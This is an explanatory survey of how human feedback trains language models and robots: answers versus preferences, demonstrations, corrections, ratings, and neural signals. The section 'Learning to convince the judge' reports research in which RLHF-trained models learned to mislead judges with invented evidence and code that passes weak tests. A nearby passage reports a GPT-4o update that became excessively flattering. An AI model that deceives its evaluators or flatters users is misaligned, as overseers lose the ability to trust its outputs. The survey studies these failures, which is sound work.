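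### Dividing a budget between answers and preferences

Raghavendra and colleagues asked how a developer should divide a fixed number of examples between written answers and preference labels. Their four tasks were summarising posts, giving helpful answers, following exact instructions and solving school mathematics problems. They carried out more than 1,000 training runs on models with up to 8 billion parameters, using between 100 and 20,000 examples. Each model learned first from the written answers and then from the preference labels, mostly through direct preference optimisation (DPO).

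With fewer than 1,000 examples, written answers alone worked best. Above that, the best mixtures contained a growing share of preferences, often about three for every written answer. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter written answers did as well as 20,000 with three quarters. At the human prices above, 1,000 written answers cost between $500 and $1,000, so preferences could become worth adding early in most commercial projects.

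Leaving out written answers worked badly, especially in mathematics. The original model often gave an answer with no working, and training it on 10,000 preferences barely changed its accuracy. Spending less than 10% of the budget on written answers first improved mathematics results by 15–20%.

Unlike the coffee arm's labels, the preference data already contained examples of success, namely step-by-step solutions. Raghavendra and colleagues think the obstacle was DPO's penalty for moving away from the original model, which kept the trained model close to one that tended to skip the steps. Weakening the penalty helped slightly, but a few written answers helped much more because they changed the model that DPO started from.

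These experiments compare two kinds of training data more than two kinds of human input. Each preference example contains two complete answers, one of them good enough to imitate. A person or model has to write both, so someone who only picks the better answer contributes much less than the example contains. For the mathematics task, GPT-4o produced both the written answers and the preferences.

The result mostly held when the researchers varied the price of a written answer from ten times that of a preference to a fifth of it. Written answers were the better purchase only when the budget was small or they were much cheaper. In mathematics, though, even the best mixture was only modestly better than written answers alone. The experiments also used fixed sets of preferences and fairly small models, so the threshold of 1,000 may not apply to a large model that keeps producing new answers for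 people to judge.

### Learning to convince the judge

A model trained on approval can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about long passages and with programming problems, because researchers can verify the answers to both. They had 35 people judge the answers and 10 students judge the programs, and compared the verdicts on the model's output from before and after reinforcement learning.

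The table gives the rise in approval, the share of verdicts that were wrong, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from judgments of similar arguments | +6 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
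| Questions, reward learned from general chatbot preferences | +9 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | +14 points | 31% → 46% | +18 points |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the judges ended up less accurate than chance. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtly faulty arguments. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for.

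Nobody had instructed the models to mislead. A detection method that worked almost perfectly on planted flaws did no better than chance here. The pattern resembles what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, in which training rewards a policy for making judges overestimate its performance.

Time pressure probably contributed. People had three minutes to judge each answer, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take roughly 15 minutes to read in full. The experiment therefore resembles a labelling job in which speed matters, but it doesn't show that careful judges would be misled as often.

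The programming result is weaker evidence about human approval, because the training reward came from a program rather than a person. The program rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because their students also relied on a few simple tests. Its results matched the students' judgments nearly as well as those judgments matched one another. But the experiment also shows that incorrect code can pass an automatic check as easily as it can get past a hurried person, so replacing human labels with tests helps only if the tests are thorough.

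In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. User ratings are almost free to collect, but users may rate an answer highly because it pleases them.

### Why robots start with demonstrations

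Most robot training begins with teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot while it records its camera images and movements. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes imitating such recordings as the simplest way to obtain a policy. The recordings contain the observations and actions the robot will need at work, and training on them requires no reward.

A robot learning from scratch by trial and error would almost never complete a task with as many steps as making an espresso. Dong Jing (2026), in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年*, reports a talk in which Yao Maoqing, an executive at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, warned that one failure can destroy parts or even a whole robot.

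Demonstrations remain central to commercial robotics. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes the robotics company's work with partners whose machines include kitchen robots and a wheel loader. In each case, the partners collected demonstrations, trained a model, tested it and used its failures to decide what to demonstrate next. This process is a looser version of DAgger, because the expert doesn't have to label every state the robot reaches.

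Physical Intelligence's announcement of an earlier model, *π\*0.6* (2025), explains why demonstrations aren't enough. It is fairly easy to get a robot to succeed half the time, but hard to get it to succeed every time, because an imitator's errors compound. Imitation also tends to limit the robot to the speed of the person steering it. This is a serious limit in a factory, because teleoperating a robot is often slower than doing the job by hand.

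### Adding corrections and practice

π\*0.6 is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, combined demonstrations, corrections and reinforcement learning to train it:

1. The model learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots, then from demonstrations of one particular task.
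2. The robot attempted the task. People recorded whether each attempt succeeded, and in some attempts an expert took over by teleoperation to correct a mistake.
3. A second network, the value function, learned to predict how many steps remained until success. Failed attempts got a large penalty.
4. The program marked an action as positive if it improved the robot's prospects by more than a set threshold, and as negative otherwise. It marked every human correction as positive.
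5. The model trained on all the actions, good and bad, with the marks as an extra input. When it later performed the task, the program asked it for positive actions.

Suppose the value function predicts that 400 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 320. The robot has made 80 steps of progress in 50, so the advantage of its actions is +30. If it fumbles and the prediction falls only to 380, the advantage is −30. A 200-second attempt at 50 actions a second contains 10,000 actions, and this calculation lets one success label help score all of them.

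The table shows the results of practice that started from a model already trained on demonstrations of the task. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

| Task | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Throughput up by half, success above 90% |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | Two rounds of 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success |
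| Assembling boxes | Two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections | Throughput doubled, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
| Making espresso | Unaided attempts and corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved, success above 90% |
| Folding varied laundry | Unaided attempts and corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved, success below 90% |

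If espresso making ended at around 90% success and failures were halved, it started at around 80%. But the company announced that the success rate more than doubled, which would put the starting point below 50%. The paper's more modest figure is safer to use.

The robot clearly performed better after practice than with its existing demonstrations alone, but the experiments don't show whether more demonstrations would have helped as much. No comparison group received extra demonstrations that took the same amount of human time. The box task used 1,920 attempts of up to ten minutes each, or at most 320 hours of robot time, and people had to label the outcomes and reset the scene. On the T-shirt task, though, more demonstrations alone would probably not have matched the gain in speed if the people steering the robot were already working as fast as they could.

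The experiments also don't isolate the value of corrections. Robots improved at the T-shirt tasks without any, while every robot that learned to assemble boxes received them. Amin and colleagues found that taking over disrupts the robot's attempt, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections don't improve subtle qualities such as speed. They see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone.

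In this method, people rate each whole attempt as a success or a failure instead of giving preference labels. That makes sense when a rater can tell from the folded shirt whether the robot succeeded. Comparing attempts would mean reviewing two of them, and two successful attempts may differ mostly in speed, which a clock can measure. Preferences can still train robots, and Amin and colleagues mention earlier research that used DPO to improve picking and placing.

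### Learning from bad attempts

A newer model uses ratings to make poor demonstrations useful. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained one general model on demonstrations, human corrections, first-person videos of people and recordings of earlier robots, including their failures. Copying all of this indiscriminately would have taught the robot to mix good and bad behaviour, so people scored the quality of attempts from 1 to 5 and marked the segments with mistakes. A program recorded how long each attempt took.

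During training, the model received these labels as part of its instructions. In use, its instructions request quality 5, no mistakes and a fast time. Because the labels identify the kind of behaviour being copied, the model can learn something about how objects move even from a failed attempt, without becoming more likely to fail.

The general model roughly matched the separate π\*0.6 models on their own tasks, and it was faster at box assembly and varied laundry. It did worse when the researchers removed the quality, mistake and speed labels, and also when they left out the recordings of robots working by themselves. This is good evidence that ratings can add something to demonstrations, though the researchers didn't compare the time spent rating with the time needed for more teleoperation. The model also still depended on reinforcement learning, because some of its best examples came from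 the robots that had already practised.

People could also teach π0.7 by talking to it. One person gave it step-by-step instructions for loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task it hadn't trained on. Ai and colleagues describe using such sessions to train the model to produce the instructions itself. Spoken coaching could replace some demonstrations when the robot can already make the individual movements and only has to learn their order.

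### Reducing the need for teleoperation

Yao told the Shanghai forum that robots have at least 10,000 times less training data than leading language models. One response is to record people doing ordinary tasks, which requires no robot or teleoperator. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model pre-trained on more than a million hours of first-person video, compared with the tens of thousands of hours of robot demonstrations used to train π\*0.6. The video contains no robot commands, so the model has to learn how hand movements correspond to gripper movements.

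Another response is to let robots practise many tasks together. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, argue that adapting general robot models through human supervision is often too expensive. In their experiments, reinforcement learning improved a model on its training tasks and on new ones. Training on a wider range of tasks helped more. Methods that learned to estimate the value of actions carried over to new tasks better than methods that imitated the robot's successful attempts.

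This works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, as Korniak and colleagues assume. Demonstrations are the usual way to get a model to that level, just as a few hundred written answers prepared language models to learn from preferences.

Claims about robots at work are harder to assess. According to Dong, AgiBot reported 99.99% success on an electronics production line and described reinforcement learning across a hundred robots. Without a success rate from before the reinforcement learning, nobody can tell how much it contributed. Confirming such a low failure rate would also take about 30,000 attempts without a failure. A customer quoted by Physical Intelligence says newer models work faster and tire its remote intervention team less, so people were still stepping in when the robots got stuck.

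### Why neural signals haven't followed

No company appears to train a widely used language model or robot on neural signals. InstructGPT learned from written answers and rankings, and the robot model π0.7 learned from teleoperation, corrections, ratings and video. The closest equivalents are research projects, such as Harada and Oseki's small language model trained on choices that a decoder made using EEG.

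Equipment is one barrier to using neural signals. OpenAI found some of InstructGPT's contractors through Upwork, a freelancing website, and a contractor can rank answers on any computer. Recording their brain signals would mean sending out headsets and checking that each one fits, or bringing people into a laboratory.

The calibration time alone might be acceptable. Wang and colleagues needed 25 minutes of practice and calibration per person, or about 17 hours for 40 contractors. Repeating this every day would take about 5% of an eight-hour shift. The quality of the signal is a bigger problem. When tested on people whose data they hadn't been trained on, Wyman and Hirshfield's decoders could barely detect the response to a word that didn't fit its context. A factual error in a long answer is likely to be even harder to detect, because it may not produce a sudden reaction at any particular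 word, and if the model has convinced the reader, the error won't produce a reaction at all.

Errors are easier to see in robots than in language models, but as a robot improved and made fewer errors, a growing share of a neural decoder's alarms would be false. A person looking at the finished box can give a better answer than the decoder in seconds.

Brain signals might be more useful for finding when a mistake happened. π0.7's annotators had to mark mistakes in recordings. An error potential from a person already supervising the robot could provide a rough time stamp, though a handheld button could often do the same.

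Recording labellers' brain signals raises legal and ethical questions that recording their mouse clicks doesn't. UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology isn't legally binding, but it calls on governments to protect neural data and mental privacy, and it warns against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity. Labelling is paid work, and a recording that shows whether a contractor objected to an answer may also show whether they were paying attention. A contractor's consent means little if they would lose the job for refusing to wear the headset. The company would also have to store recordings that could reveal more about its workers as decoders improve.

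### What adoption can show

How widely a feedback channel is used depends heavily on how easily a company can produce something for people to judge. A language model can write nine answers in seconds, while a robot needs minutes for each attempt and someone to reset the scene. This could explain why rankings are common for text and success labels are common for robots, even if both are equally informative about what people want.

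Existing tools reinforce these choices. A small company that fine-tunes a robot model through a service built around demonstrations will probably collect demonstrations, even if its robot would have learned faster from preferences. DPO made it easy to train on pairs of answers, which encourages developers to publish more datasets of pairs.

A company's change of method is more informative than its continued use of the same one. When a company that already has a large teleoperation team pays for hundreds of hours of robot practice, it presumably expects more from that practice than from spending the same money on demonstrations. That expectation can be wrong, and companies also copy each other.

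The absence of neural signals in practice could have several explanations, including high costs, weak decoders and a lack of useful information in the signal. Decoding experiments are better evidence than adoption for choosing between them. Adoption is an especially poor guide to what would help people who can't press a button, because companies that hire contractors to click on preferred outputs and teleoperators to steer robots have little commercial reason to develop a channel for people who can't do those jobs.
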